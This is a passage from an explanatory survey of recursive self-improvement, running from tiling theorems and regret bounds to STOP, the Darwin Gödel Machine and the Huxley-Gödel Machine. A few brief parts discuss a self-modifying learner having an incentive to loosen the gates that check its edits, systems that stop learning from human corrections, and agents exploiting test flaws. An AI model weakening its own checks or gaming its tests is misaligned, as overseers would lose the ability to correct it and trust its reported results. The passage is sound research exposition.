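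One consequence is that the inductor trusts its own later probabilities: given that its later probability for φ will be above p, its present probability for φ is at least about p. Suppose the inductor puts a 50% chance on next month's price of φ being above $0.90, and a ticket pays $1 if that happens and φ is also true. If the ticket cost only $0.30, a trader could buy it and sell it for at least $0.90 whenever the price of φ rose that high. If the 50% is accurate, the trader would receive at least $0.45 on average for every $0.30 spent. Repeating this with many statements would bring unlimited profits, so in the long run such tickets must cost at least about $0.45. The present probability of φ, given a future price above $0.90, is therefore at least about 0.45/0.50, or 90%.

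The result avoids a contradiction because the trust is approximate and holds only in the long run. It gives no assurance about a decision the system has to make today, and Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. It also concerns trust in beliefs, whereas approving a successor requires trust in its actions. Demski and Martín Soto tried to base a decision procedure on logical induction, but this did not lead to a tiling theorem.

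### Agents that have no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if the first does not prefer to modify the second when it has the chance. Many ordinary decision rules do not meet this definition.

Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that decides afresh will refuse. If such an agent could foresee the offer, it would want to rewrite itself before the flip so that it pays.

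Updateless decision theory removes this incentive by having the agent choose the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues give a simple proof that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if rewards depend only on what it does and not on how its code is written. But they find the result unsatisfying because the agent's later selves have nothing left to decide.

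A more realistic version chooses each response when it is needed, which creates a coordination problem. In one example, an agent chooses between a green and a red button, loses its memory of the choice and then chooses again. It receives $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns a probability below 1/3 to its other choice being green, red has the higher expected reward, even though choosing green twice would be best. An agent that could settle on red in this way would have a reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to assume that such problems don't occur.

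In the main proof, the agent considers an edit that would force it to take some action b in a later situation. The edit is worth as much as acting the same way unedited, given that b will follow. But the agent knows that its unedited later self will choose the best action by the same rule. Forcing b can't improve on that, so the agent never strictly prefers the edit. This holds even if the agent doesn't know which action it will choose later.

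The theorems rest on strong assumptions. Each edit may change only one response and may not trigger other edits, which excludes rewriting a whole program. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it had already made that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They present the theorems as mathematical sketches.

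A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows errors in these estimates. It argues that the errors add up but are not amplified, so an agent whose estimates are off by 0.02 in total would prefer an edit by at most 0.02, and that the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. This still requires either an assumption about how choices in different situations are related or that the agent keep exploring.

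Even with weaker assumptions, the conclusion would be only that an agent has no reason to abandon its way of making decisions. Recursive self-improvement also requires the agent to recognize a better successor. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats trust in a more intelligent successor as a harder version of the tiling problem.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

A self-improving program could accept successors based on tests, as programmers do, and go back to the old version if one failed. It would then never need to prove that T is sound, so Löb's theorem would not be an obstacle. A record of results would also help with the button problem, since a program that had postponed pressing the button a thousand times would have evidence that waiting doesn't work.

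Another objection is that a program could simply require a safety proof with every change and accept that it will reject some safe changes that have no proof. *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* contains a reply pointing out that MIRI's work starts from exactly this strategy. The Löbian obstacle blocks the obvious argument for any successor that goes on using the same theory to make its own decisions, so it isn't limited to rare safe changes that happen to lack proofs.

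The case for proof is stronger when a single bad rewrite could be irreversible. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a million rewrites have a 63% chance of causing at least one. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million independent tests without a failure, under conditions like those the successor will face. Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use some form of formal logic when they need very high confidence about a successor's source code. They concede that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, so a proof about the code would still leave other risks.

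Tests remove the Löbian obstacle but not the problem of Vingean reflection. A more capable successor will meet situations that the tests didn't include and make choices that its predecessor couldn't have predicted. Good test results are evidence about those choices only if the successor keeps reasoning as it did during the tests. This is again a general claim about how it reasons, though now the claim only has to be probable. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system that weighed heuristic arguments instead of proofs might be able to trust its own conclusions without running into Löb's theorem. The idea can't be tested yet because nobody has a clear enough picture of how such a system would work.

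A program can also avoid needing self-trust by never handing over control. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying program could mean protecting some of its code from rewrites. In the dam example, the faster program would search for proofs and pass them to the old one, which would check each proof in T and move the gates itself. The old program wouldn't have to trust the new one, because checking one proof doesn't require a general claim about T. But the part that checks proofs and moves the gates could then never be improved.

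## Learning which algorithms work best

A program can also choose among algorithms by running them and recording how well they do, without proving anything about them. The program that controls the dam, for example, could test ten routines for forecasting rain on last year's weather and rely on the one with the smallest errors. Past results don't prove that the routine will be right tomorrow, so a program that learns this way can't certify each change as a Gödel machine does. It may still have a guarantee about its total results over a long series of decisions.

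### Regret

Regret measures a learner against the best strategy in a comparison set. If the learner receives a reward r(t) at step t, and that strategy would have received r*(t), then the regret after T steps is

Regret(T) = [r*(1) + r*(2) + … + r*(T)] − [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)].

Suppose a program has to sort a long series of lists and has two sorting routines. Routine A takes 3 seconds per list on average and routine B takes 1 second, but the times vary and the program doesn't know which routine is faster. Always using B is the best strategy, so each use of A adds 2 seconds to the regret on average. The table compares three rules for testing. For the first rule, assume a 1% chance that the tests favour A by luck. For the other two, assume the program uses B on all the remaining lists.

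| Rule | Expected regret after 10,000 lists | After 1,000,000 lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test each routine ten times, then keep the faster one forever | 220 seconds | 20,020 seconds |
| Test A on every hundredth list | 200 seconds | 20,000 seconds |
| Test A on lists 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on | 200 seconds | 2,000 seconds |

Under the first two rules, the average regret stays at about 0.02 seconds per list however long the program runs. Under the third, it falls from 0.02 to 0.002 seconds and keeps shrinking towards zero, although the total regret still grows. To bring the average towards zero, the learner has to keep testing, but less and less often. If it stops, it may be stuck with a bad choice, and if it tests at a constant rate, it keeps losing time on slower algorithms.

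### A sorter that adapts to its inputs

*Self-Improving Algorithms* (Ailon, Chazelle and colleagues, 2009) solves a harder problem than choosing between two routines. Its learner builds a sorting method to suit its inputs, which are lists drawn one after another from an unknown random source. After a training phase, the sorter's expected time per list is within a constant factor of the best possible for that source.

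Suppose a company ranks its 1,000 shops by their takings every evening. If every order of the shops were equally likely, any method that works by comparing numbers would need at least about 8,530 comparisons on average. But an airport shop nearly always takes more than a village kiosk, so many orders hardly ever occur. Entropy measures how much uncertainty about the order remains:

H = sum of p × log2(1/p) over all possible orders,

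where p is the probability of each order. If there are 2^h equally likely orders, the entropy is h bits.

Each comparison gives a yes or a no, and the answers together must identify the order, so they form a code for it. By Claude Shannon's coding theorem, no such code can use fewer than H bits on average, so a sorter needs at least H comparisons on average. It also needs n steps to write out n numbers. Ailon and colleagues' sorter runs in time proportional to n + H, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

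In one of their examples, each number has two possible values, both picked at random in advance, and takes either one with equal probability. A list of 1,000 numbers then has at most 2^1000 possible orders, so the entropy is at most 1,000 bits. A sorter can save comparisons by using what many lists have in common. Any single list still looks thoroughly shuffled, so a sorter that searches for patterns within one list would need about as many comparisons as for a random order.

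In the first part of training, the sorter sorts about ten of the company's lists by an ordinary method. It merges their 10,000 numbers into one sorted list and keeps every tenth number. These 1,000 numbers become the boundaries of buckets, which are narrow around common amounts of takings and wide around rare ones. Only a few numbers from each later list should therefore fall into each bucket. Roughgarden's (2010) lecture notes, also called *Self-Improving Algorithms*, show that with a suitable number of training lists, the square of the number of items in a bucket almost certainly averages at most 20. Even a crude method can then sort all the buckets in time proportional to n.

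The sorter still has to find the right bucket for each number quickly. During the rest of training, it counts how often each shop's takings fall into each bucket, then builds a separate search tree for each shop that checks the likely buckets first. For example, if a shop's takings fall into the same bucket on 90% of evenings, two comparisons are enough to confirm it. On the other evenings, the sorter needs about ten more comparisons for an ordinary search through all the buckets, so the average is about three instead of ten.

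These searches come close to the entropy bound because the shops' buckets are easy to find once the order of the shops is known. Given that order, merging the sorted takings with the sorted bucket boundaries takes about 2n comparisons and shows which bucket each shop belongs in. The buckets together therefore contain at most about H + 2n bits of information. If the shops' takings are independent, this total is the sum of the information in each shop's bucket, so searching for each shop separately is no less efficient than searching for them all together.

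If a public holiday raises takings at every shop, their takings are not independent. The first few figures would show that it is a holiday, but the search trees for the other shops would not adjust for it. Ailon and colleagues prove that some assumption like independence is necessary. A sorter that could adapt in this way to every possible source would need memory that grows exponentially with n log n, because too many sources require different series of comparisons, and even 20 items have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders.

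*A Generalization of Self-Improving Algorithms* (2020) relaxes the independence assumption by allowing items in the same group, such as all the shops in one town, to depend on one another. The algorithm has to find the groups itself. It still sorts in optimal time, up to a constant factor, and takes nearly optimal time for Delaunay triangulation, which joins points in the plane into triangles.

These results bound the final sorter's running time, the training time and the memory needed. For lists of n items, training takes on the order of n^ε lists and fails with probability at most 1/n. Choosing a smaller ε saves training time and memory, but the final sorter then takes up to about 1/ε times as long. A guarantee of being within a constant factor of the best sorter is weaker than vanishing average regret, because a sorter that takes twice as long as the best one adds regret with every list.

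The sorter also improves itself only in a narrow sense. The search trees stay fixed after training, and the procedure that built them never changes. If the company replaced all its shops, the sorter would need a second training phase as long as the first, because it would be no better at learning than before.

### Learning about programs by running them

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way for learning to also improve the learning process. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) updates a research programme she first described in 2018. The programme starts from Hutter's AIXI and aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. One of its directions concerns what she calls metacognitive agents.

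A metacognitive agent has the usual external channel, through which it acts on the world and observes the results. It also has an internal channel, through which it can run any program and observe the output. The agent uses these observations to form beliefs about programs it hasn't run, just as it forms beliefs about places it hasn't visited. For example, after running a route planner on a hundred small maps, it might be 90% confident that the planner will also find a good route on a large one.

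Beliefs about programs can also change beliefs about the world. Suppose a program W simulates the weather accurately but takes a week to calculate tomorrow's forecast. The agent can't wait for the result, but it can run W on past days and learn patterns in its output. If the agent becomes confident that W would output rain for tomorrow, it should expect rain. Kosoy suggests expressing all of the agent's beliefs about the world through a program that generates possible worlds. Learning more about what programs output would then help the agent plan.

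Some hypotheses about programs concern how to predict other programs. For example, the agent might hypothesize that a program G correctly predicts what route planners will do. It can test this by running G and then the planners. If G does well, the agent can rely on it for planners it has no time to run, and has then adopted a new method of learning about programs. Kosoy says that the agent can "arguably" improve its learning algorithm this way. The agent might keep the same rule for weighing hypotheses against results but use it to select far better methods than those it started with.

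### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Theorems about regret usually assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Suppose an agent faces two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a room where it earns one unit of reward per step forever, and the other to a room where it earns nothing. With no information about the doors, the agent can do no better than pick one at random. Its expected regret after 1,000 steps is 500 units, and its average regret stays at half a unit per step however long it runs. Kosoy calls such irreversible changes traps.

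Traps also make planning harder. Even if an agent has only a few simple environments to consider and knows the probability of each, finding the plan with the highest expected reward is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

The internal channel would help with planning because running a program rarely does permanent damage. Kosoy therefore proposes assuming that most programs are safe to run. If the agent survives long enough, it can learn most facts about computations and use them to approximate the best plan. But even if it learned to calculate the odds well, it would still have to guess which door is the good one if its information favoured neither.

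The assumption is also more plausible for running a program than for installing one. A failed test of a new learning algorithm wastes some time, but if the agent replaces its own learning algorithm with a broken one, it may never discover the mistake.

Kosoy also suggests that the agent start with actions known to be safe. Exploring these may reveal other safe actions, and exploring those may reveal more. Researchers could then compare the agent with the best strategy that uses only actions it can discover this way. With a rich set of possible environments, however, the agent could at best establish that a new action is approximately safe.

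Even without traps, some simple environments take very long to learn. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after typing a 20-bit password, and has to start again after each wrong attempt. This environment has a short description, and the agent can always return to the start. But the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or more than ten million keystrokes, and each extra bit roughly doubles the time. Regret can therefore be large even when an environment is simple and mistakes are reversible.

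### What remains conjecture

Logical induction, which assigns revisable probabilities to mathematical statements, is the closest existing theory. Kosoy thinks it may be useful for metacognitive agents but finds it falls short in four ways.

| Aspect | Logical induction | Kosoy's aim for metacognitive agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the guarantee covers | The quality of beliefs | Success at achieving goals in the world |
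| Speed of learning | No useful rates, and a fixed series of theorems to learn from | Fast learning, because the agent chooses which programs to run |
| Computing cost | Not a concern of the theory | Low enough for real computers |
| Learning process | Doesn't improve with what it has learned | Improves with what the agent has learned |

The right-hand column describes what Kosoy hopes to achieve. Her account of metacognitive agents contains no complete algorithm and no proven bound on their regret. One difficulty is that no computer program can correctly predict the output of every program. Any hypothesis the agent can compute will therefore be wrong about some programs, and the theory has to provide guarantees despite these errors.

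The nearest proven results concern automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, such as a turnstile that is either locked or open. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton using two kinds of query. The first returns the automaton's output on a chosen input, and the second checks a proposed complete description of the automaton and returns a counterexample if the description is wrong. The number of queries grows only as a fixed power of the number of states.

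A metacognitive agent could answer the first kind of question by running a program. It could answer the second kind by predicting outputs from its current description and treating each error as a counterexample, which also limits the number of errors. Kosoy proposes to build planning methods on these results, but it is not yet known whether this is possible. Most useful programs need far more states than a turnstile, so she wants the number of questions to depend on the length of a program's description rather than on its number of states.

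Kosoy's master's thesis analyses regret for learners whose models assign a set of probability distributions to each decision, which helps when no model with exact probabilities is correct. The analysis covers bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards. The choices don't change the situation the learner faces next, so the problems contain no traps. Kosoy lists the extension to general environments as future work.

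### Learners that outgrow their data

If a learner can change the kinds of pattern it looks for, it may gain too much freedom to fit its data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study when this destroys the guarantee that what a system learns from examples will hold for new cases. (Charles Wang, the first author, is not the Wenyi Wang who proposed the minimal procedure.)

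A learner's hypothesis class is the set of rules it can choose from. The class is distribution-free PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a rule whose error is close to the lowest in the class. This number may depend on the required accuracy and confidence, but not on the distribution the examples are drawn from.

Whether a class is learnable depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, a rule might label points on a line as positive or negative according to the sign of a polynomial. A linear polynomial changes sign at most once, so it can label two points in all four ways, but it can't label three points positive, negative, positive, as a quadratic can. In general, polynomials of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1.

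With degree 9, the learner can therefore match any labels on ten points, even labels that somebody chose by tossing a coin. It would have no errors on those ten points and be wrong about half the time on new ones. For a class with VC dimension K and m examples, the gap between measured and true error is, with 95% confidence and leaving out a constant factor, at most about

√((K + 3) / m).

With 10,000 examples, this limit is about 4 percentage points if K is 10, and 32 points if K is 1,000. If K is 10,000, the limit is about 100 points, which is too large to be informative.

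Wang and colleagues consider a learner that can raise the degree whenever this increases its utility. They prove that the guarantee still holds if and only if the union of all the classes the learner can reach has a finite VC dimension. To show that this condition is sufficient, they apply the usual error limit to the whole union. To show that it is necessary, they use the classical result that no fixed number of examples is enough for a class of infinite VC dimension. Both arguments are standard, so the main novelty is applying them to all the classes a self-modifying learner could reach.

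Limiting each class separately is not enough. Suppose every rewrite gives the learner a class with only one rule, a table of memorized labels. Each class has a VC dimension of 0, because a single rule can label a point in only one way. But if the learner can choose any table after seeing the data, the union of the classes can fit any labels.

Under stronger assumptions, self-modification is certain to destroy the guarantee. Suppose the utility increases with VC dimension, and some edit can always raise the VC dimension without worsening the fit to the current data. Each such edit increases the utility, so the learner keeps accepting them without end. In this model, the learner makes an edit only after correctly proving that it will increase utility immediately, which is a shortsighted objective. A Gödel machine has to compare rewards over its whole remaining life, so this result doesn't show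 that its proofs would lead to the same failure.

The bonus is essential to that result, because a learner whose utility measured only its fit to a fixed set of examples would stop raising the degree once it fitted them perfectly, though by then it might have memorized them. Wang and colleagues note that any learner free to raise its capacity may lose the guarantee, whether or not its utility directly rewards doing so.

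An edit that switches to a better method of fitting polynomials of the same degree leaves the hypothesis class unchanged, so it can't restore a guarantee that the class rules out. Reducing a learner's memory can destroy learnability even if the VC dimension is small. For example, rules of the form "label every whole number from k upwards as positive" have a VC dimension of 1, but there are infinitely many values of k, and a learner with only 1,000 possible memory states can distinguish at most 1,000 of them.

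### Two conditions for accepting an edit

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a new version only if it passes two gates. The capacity gate requires every new class to stay within a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K. The validation gate requires the new version to make clearly fewer errors on a separate set of examples. If measured errors in the family are within e of the true ones, the measured error must fall by at least 2e + τ, where τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting.

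Suppose e is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, so the measured error has to fall by at least 5 points. An edit that reduces it from 30% to 24% passes. The old version's true error was at least 28%, and the new version's is at most 26%, so the improvement is real. The learner can use the same validation set for every edit, as long as nobody uses the results to adjust the family or the thresholds.

The rule also limits how many edits the learner can accept, because each one lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, the learner can accept at most 20 edits. To improve further, it needs a larger family, which requires more data.

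Real computers limit the length of programs, so the VC dimension is finite, but it can still be very large. There are fewer than 2^80,001 programs of up to 10 kilobytes (80,000 bits), so if each gives yes-or-no answers, their VC dimension is at most 80,000. By the formula above, guaranteeing a gap between measured and true error below 10 percentage points would take about eight million examples. A coding agent that edits a program until it passes a few hundred tests has far too few examples for this guarantee.

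However, the guarantee covers the worst case, so learning can still succeed without it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often generalize much better than such limits predict, perhaps because real data have a helpful structure and training favours simple solutions. They argue that this is less reassuring when a system can keep increasing its own capacity. Their theorems also assume independent examples from a fixed source, so they don't apply to a system that learns from its own outputs.

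*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the argument to human feedback. A system whose capacity has grown too far might obey a hundred corrections in exactly those hundred cases and learn nothing general from them. The paper concludes that developers should care whether a self-improving system will remain teachable, as well as how it behaves today. This extension is plausible, but the theorem shows only that a worst-case guarantee disappears, not that real systems stop responding to correction.

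The two gates protect learning only if they stay in place. A learner that could gain utility by accepting more edits has a reason to loosen them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, having something outside the learner enforce them, or requiring every edit to the gates to preserve the capacity limit. In the last case, the check on those edits also needs protection, a problem they do not claim to have solved.

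## Language-model programs that rewrite themselves and test the result

People who build self-rewriting programs usually choose among rewrites by testing them on a few dozen tasks, far too few to guarantee similar results on new ones. Large language models made this approach practical by supplying much better candidates. OOPS had to try billions of program prefixes, whereas a language model can read a program and a description of its objective and write a plausible new version within minutes.

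These systems rewrite a scaffold, the ordinary code that controls when a language model is called and what happens to its output. For example, a scaffold might request ten solutions from the model, run them all and return the fastest. A coding agent is a model with a scaffold that lets it edit and run software. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such agents suit recursive self-improvement because they can edit their own code and build the next improvement on the result.

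### An improver applied to its own code

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a very small improver. A task in STOP consists of an objective u and a starting solution s, usually a piece of code. The improver I takes both, calls a language model L and returns a new solution, I(u, s, L). Its meta-objective M is the average score of the solutions it returns on a set of tasks:

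M(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over all tasks (u, s).

The improver is also a piece of code, so it can take the place of s, while M takes the place of u. Each round applies the current improver to its own text:

I_t = I_{t−1}(M, I_{t−1}, L).

In the first round, the seed improver does the following.

```
ask the model for several new versions of the seed improver
for each version v:
    for each task (u, s):
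        run v on the task to get a solution
        score the solution with u
    M(v) = average of these scores
the version with the highest M becomes the next improver
```

Suppose the model writes three versions, whose solutions score 58%, 66% and 61% on average. The second version then runs the next round, using its own method of prompting the model and choosing among the answers. This method may be quite different from the seed's.

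Scoring a candidate improver takes many calls because the candidate has to carry out a full improvement on each task. If it may call the model and the objective up to ten times each per task, testing it on five tasks can take 100 calls in total, and comparing ten candidates can take 1,000. The model receives a description of the meta-objective but not the individual tasks, so it can't write their solutions into the improver.

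### Results with GPT-4 and weaker models

The main test was learning parity with noise. A program receives ten-bit strings, each with a label showing whether a hidden selection of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. Zelikman and colleagues chose this problem partly because solutions to better-known problems are easier to find online.

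With GPT-4, the average score on new instances across five independent runs rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Individual runs could still get worse, because an improver that writes better parity programs isn't always better at rewriting improvers. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, from the fourth round of a run, on five other problems without further changes.

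| Problem | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

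This is good evidence of a better improver, because both versions start from the same solutions and the problems were not used in the self-improvement. However, the result covers only one improver, which Zelikman and colleagues chose because it performed well.

GPT-4 wrote several kinds of search into its improvers:

- Beam search keeps the best few solutions and tries to improve each of them.
- Many of its genetic algorithms changed random characters, which hardly ever works, but others asked the model to mutate and combine solutions.
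- Some improvers split a program into functions and worked on one at a time.
- Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution in order to escape a local optimum, but does so less often as the search goes on.
- Others varied how random the model's answers were, becoming more cautious as the budget ran out.
- Bandit methods treat scores as uncertain and give more tests to promising solutions.

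Some of these did not survive the scoring. GPT-4's beam search resembles a well-known scaffold published after this version's training data ended in 2021.

Weaker models made their improvers worse on average. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. In one failure, the improver made random replacements in the lines of whatever program it received. If each line has a 2% chance of breaking, a ten-line program still works 82% of the time, but a hundred-line improver still works only 13% of the time. A method that does little harm to a short solution can therefore break the improver when the improver applies it to itself. With Mixtral, an open model, performance declined more slowly because the changes were mostly harmless, such as better documentation.

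STOP does not change the language model itself, so Zelikman and colleagues did not call it full recursive self-improvement. They also did not believe that its scaffolds were better than the ones experts wrote by hand.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems applied the idea to complete coding agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own code while running. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), the agent with the best results so far edits the code to produce the next agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how one part of the agent studies the earlier versions and proposes a change, and another part implements it. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), SICA's reported score rose from 17% to 53% on a random selection of coding tasks.

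Always building on the best agent can lead to a dead end. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore kept an archive of agents, including weak ones. Their first agent consisted of a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each of 80 iterations then produced a new agent in four steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from the archive at random. The chance is roughly proportional to an agent's score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has, but never zero.
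2. The parent examines the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It implements the feature in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

This archive would have kept program B, the low-scoring stepping stone in the invented example about Wang's 2018 model. In one actual run, the final agent descended from two agents that had scored lower than their parents.

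Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. In SWE-bench, an agent receives the code of a Python project and a description of a change to make, and tests check the result. The Verified version is a subset from which people had removed unsolvable tasks. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks require a solution in a single file. To save money, the researchers first tested each agent on ten tasks and gave more only to those that did well enough. On SWE-bench, the top agents went on to 60 and then 200 tasks.

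The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all of Polyglot. The useful changes were fairly ordinary. For example, the first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could view selected lines and replace specific text. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to pick the best.

The changes often improved performance with other models too. Zhang and colleagues ran the SWE-bench search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they switched both agents to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the final one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot, but the agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench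 score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and, according to press reports, cost about $22,000. The system could not change its language model, the archive or the way it chose parents. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for later work.

### What the comparisons with simpler versions tested

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler ones. In the first, the original agent wrote every modification, so improved agents never did the rewriting. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The second had no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code, so a single bad change made further progress harder. The full system did better than both on each benchmark.

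The first comparison shows that letting the rewriting agent change helps. But as *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) argues, it doesn't directly show that later agents are better at rewriting. The two searches soon contain different agents, which receive different test records and propose changes to different code. A direct test would have an early agent and a late one improve the same program with the same budget. STOP's experiments did this by comparing successive improvers on the same tasks and starting solutions.

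The setting also favoured self-improvement, because modifying an agent is itself a coding task and so draws on the skill that the benchmarks test.

### The luckiest of eighty agents

An agent sometimes scores high by exploiting a flaw in its test, but luck alone can also produce a misleadingly high score. Suppose a run produces 80 agents, none of them better than the first. Each agent attempts 60 tasks and has an even chance of passing each one. An average agent passes 30 tasks, but the best of the 80 will pass about 39. The run therefore appears to have raised the score from 50% to about 65%, but on 60 new tasks the winner would fall back to about 50%.

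Suppose that one of the 80 agents really has improved and passes 60% of tasks. With ties broken at random, it comes first only about one time in five, because any of the other 79 may match or beat its score by chance. If each agent made 600 attempts instead of 60, the better one would almost always win, but the total would rise from 4,800 attempts to 48,000.

Scores on real benchmarks vary less than in this example, because agents nearly always pass some tasks and nearly always fail others. But a search has other sources of randomness. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) notes that a chance result can determine which agent comes next, so two runs that begin identically may diverge.

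The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent had scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were not easier for it. Some of the apparent gain on the 50 tasks therefore came from luck or from changes that suited those tasks, though the score on the full benchmark still more than doubled.

The usual precaution is to choose the best agent on one set of tasks and measure it on another. This gives an unbiased final score, but the search may still have spent hours developing the descendants of an agent that scored well by chance.

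### Scoring a whole line of descent

Even an exact score may be a poor guide to which agent to modify next, because an agent that codes well may produce disappointing descendants. Wenyi Wang and colleagues addressed both problems in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, released in October 2025.

The researchers first measured how well agents' own scores had predicted their descendants' scores in completed runs. They correlated each agent's score with the highest score among its descendants, giving more weight to agents with more tests. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA. On Polyglot, the figures were 0.38 and 0.27. A correlation of 0.29 means that agents' own scores account for only about 8% of the variation in their best descendants' scores. Noise may explain some of this weakness,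 since a score from ten tests would predict little even if better coders always had better descendants.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It adds up the results of the whole clade:

clade score = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade.

In this invented example, each agent has two children and every agent has taken 20 tests.

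| Agent | Own result | First child | Second child | Clade score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 28/60, or 47% |
| B | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 36/60, or 60% |

A search that used only the agents' own scores would rank A above B, even though B has produced much better descendants. A clade score is also less noisy than an agent's own score because it is based on more tests.

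Wang and colleagues found that the clade score had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's performance on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. They left out the agent's own tests and the branch containing its best descendant, so that no result was used to predict itself. The comparison is still not quite even, because the clade score uses results from other descendants, which exist only after the search has explored that line. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade score is just its own score.

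### Choosing between new agents and more tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent on a whole batch of tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides after each test whether to run another or to create a new agent. It creates one whenever

N^0.6 ≥ number of agents,

where N is the number of tests so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. The average number of tests per agent therefore rises from about 6 to about 15 as the run continues.

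The machine chooses a parent by Thompson sampling. It draws a random pass rate for each clade from the range that the clade's results make plausible, then picks the clade with the highest draw. If one clade has passed 6 of 10 tests and another 60 of 100, both draws centre on about 60%, but the first typically varies by about 14 percentage points and the second by about 5. Clades with few tests are therefore still picked sometimes. As the budget runs out, the machine narrows these ranges and concentrates on the best clades. It chooses which agent to test next in the same way, but uses each agent's own results instead of its clade's.

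Running many tests at once introduced another bias. Agents usually finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones, so the first results to arrive make an agent look better than it is. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass all of their first ten tests, but their scores then dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

### How closely this imitates a Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a machine with access to each agent's true potential could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. An agent's true potential is the expected performance of the agent that the search would finally select from its clade (the original agent and its descendants). This measure resembles the consistent score in Wang's 2018 model.

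Suppose a parent agent solves 50% of tasks, its new child solves 45%, and there is time for one more rewrite. The better of the two remaining agents will solve 52% of tasks on average if the parent does the rewrite, and 58% if the child does. The machine should therefore accept the child, even though the child currently solves fewer tasks. If there were no time for another rewrite, the machine should keep the parent.

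The proof is short because its assumptions remove most of what makes a Gödel machine difficult:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, so a machine loses nothing by working badly during the search.
- Tests are repeatable, and an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test.
- Each rewrite costs exactly one unit of a known budget.
- Finding proofs costs nothing.
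- The axioms are complete and include full knowledge of the objective.

Under these conditions, the true potential is exactly the quantity that a Gödel machine is designed to maximize when choosing between parent and child, so a system with access to this value would not need a proof. The Huxley-Gödel Machine does not have access to it and estimates the best future result from an average of past test results. The theorem therefore establishes what a good score should measure, but does not show that the machine's choices are close to optimal.

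### Gains of a few tasks

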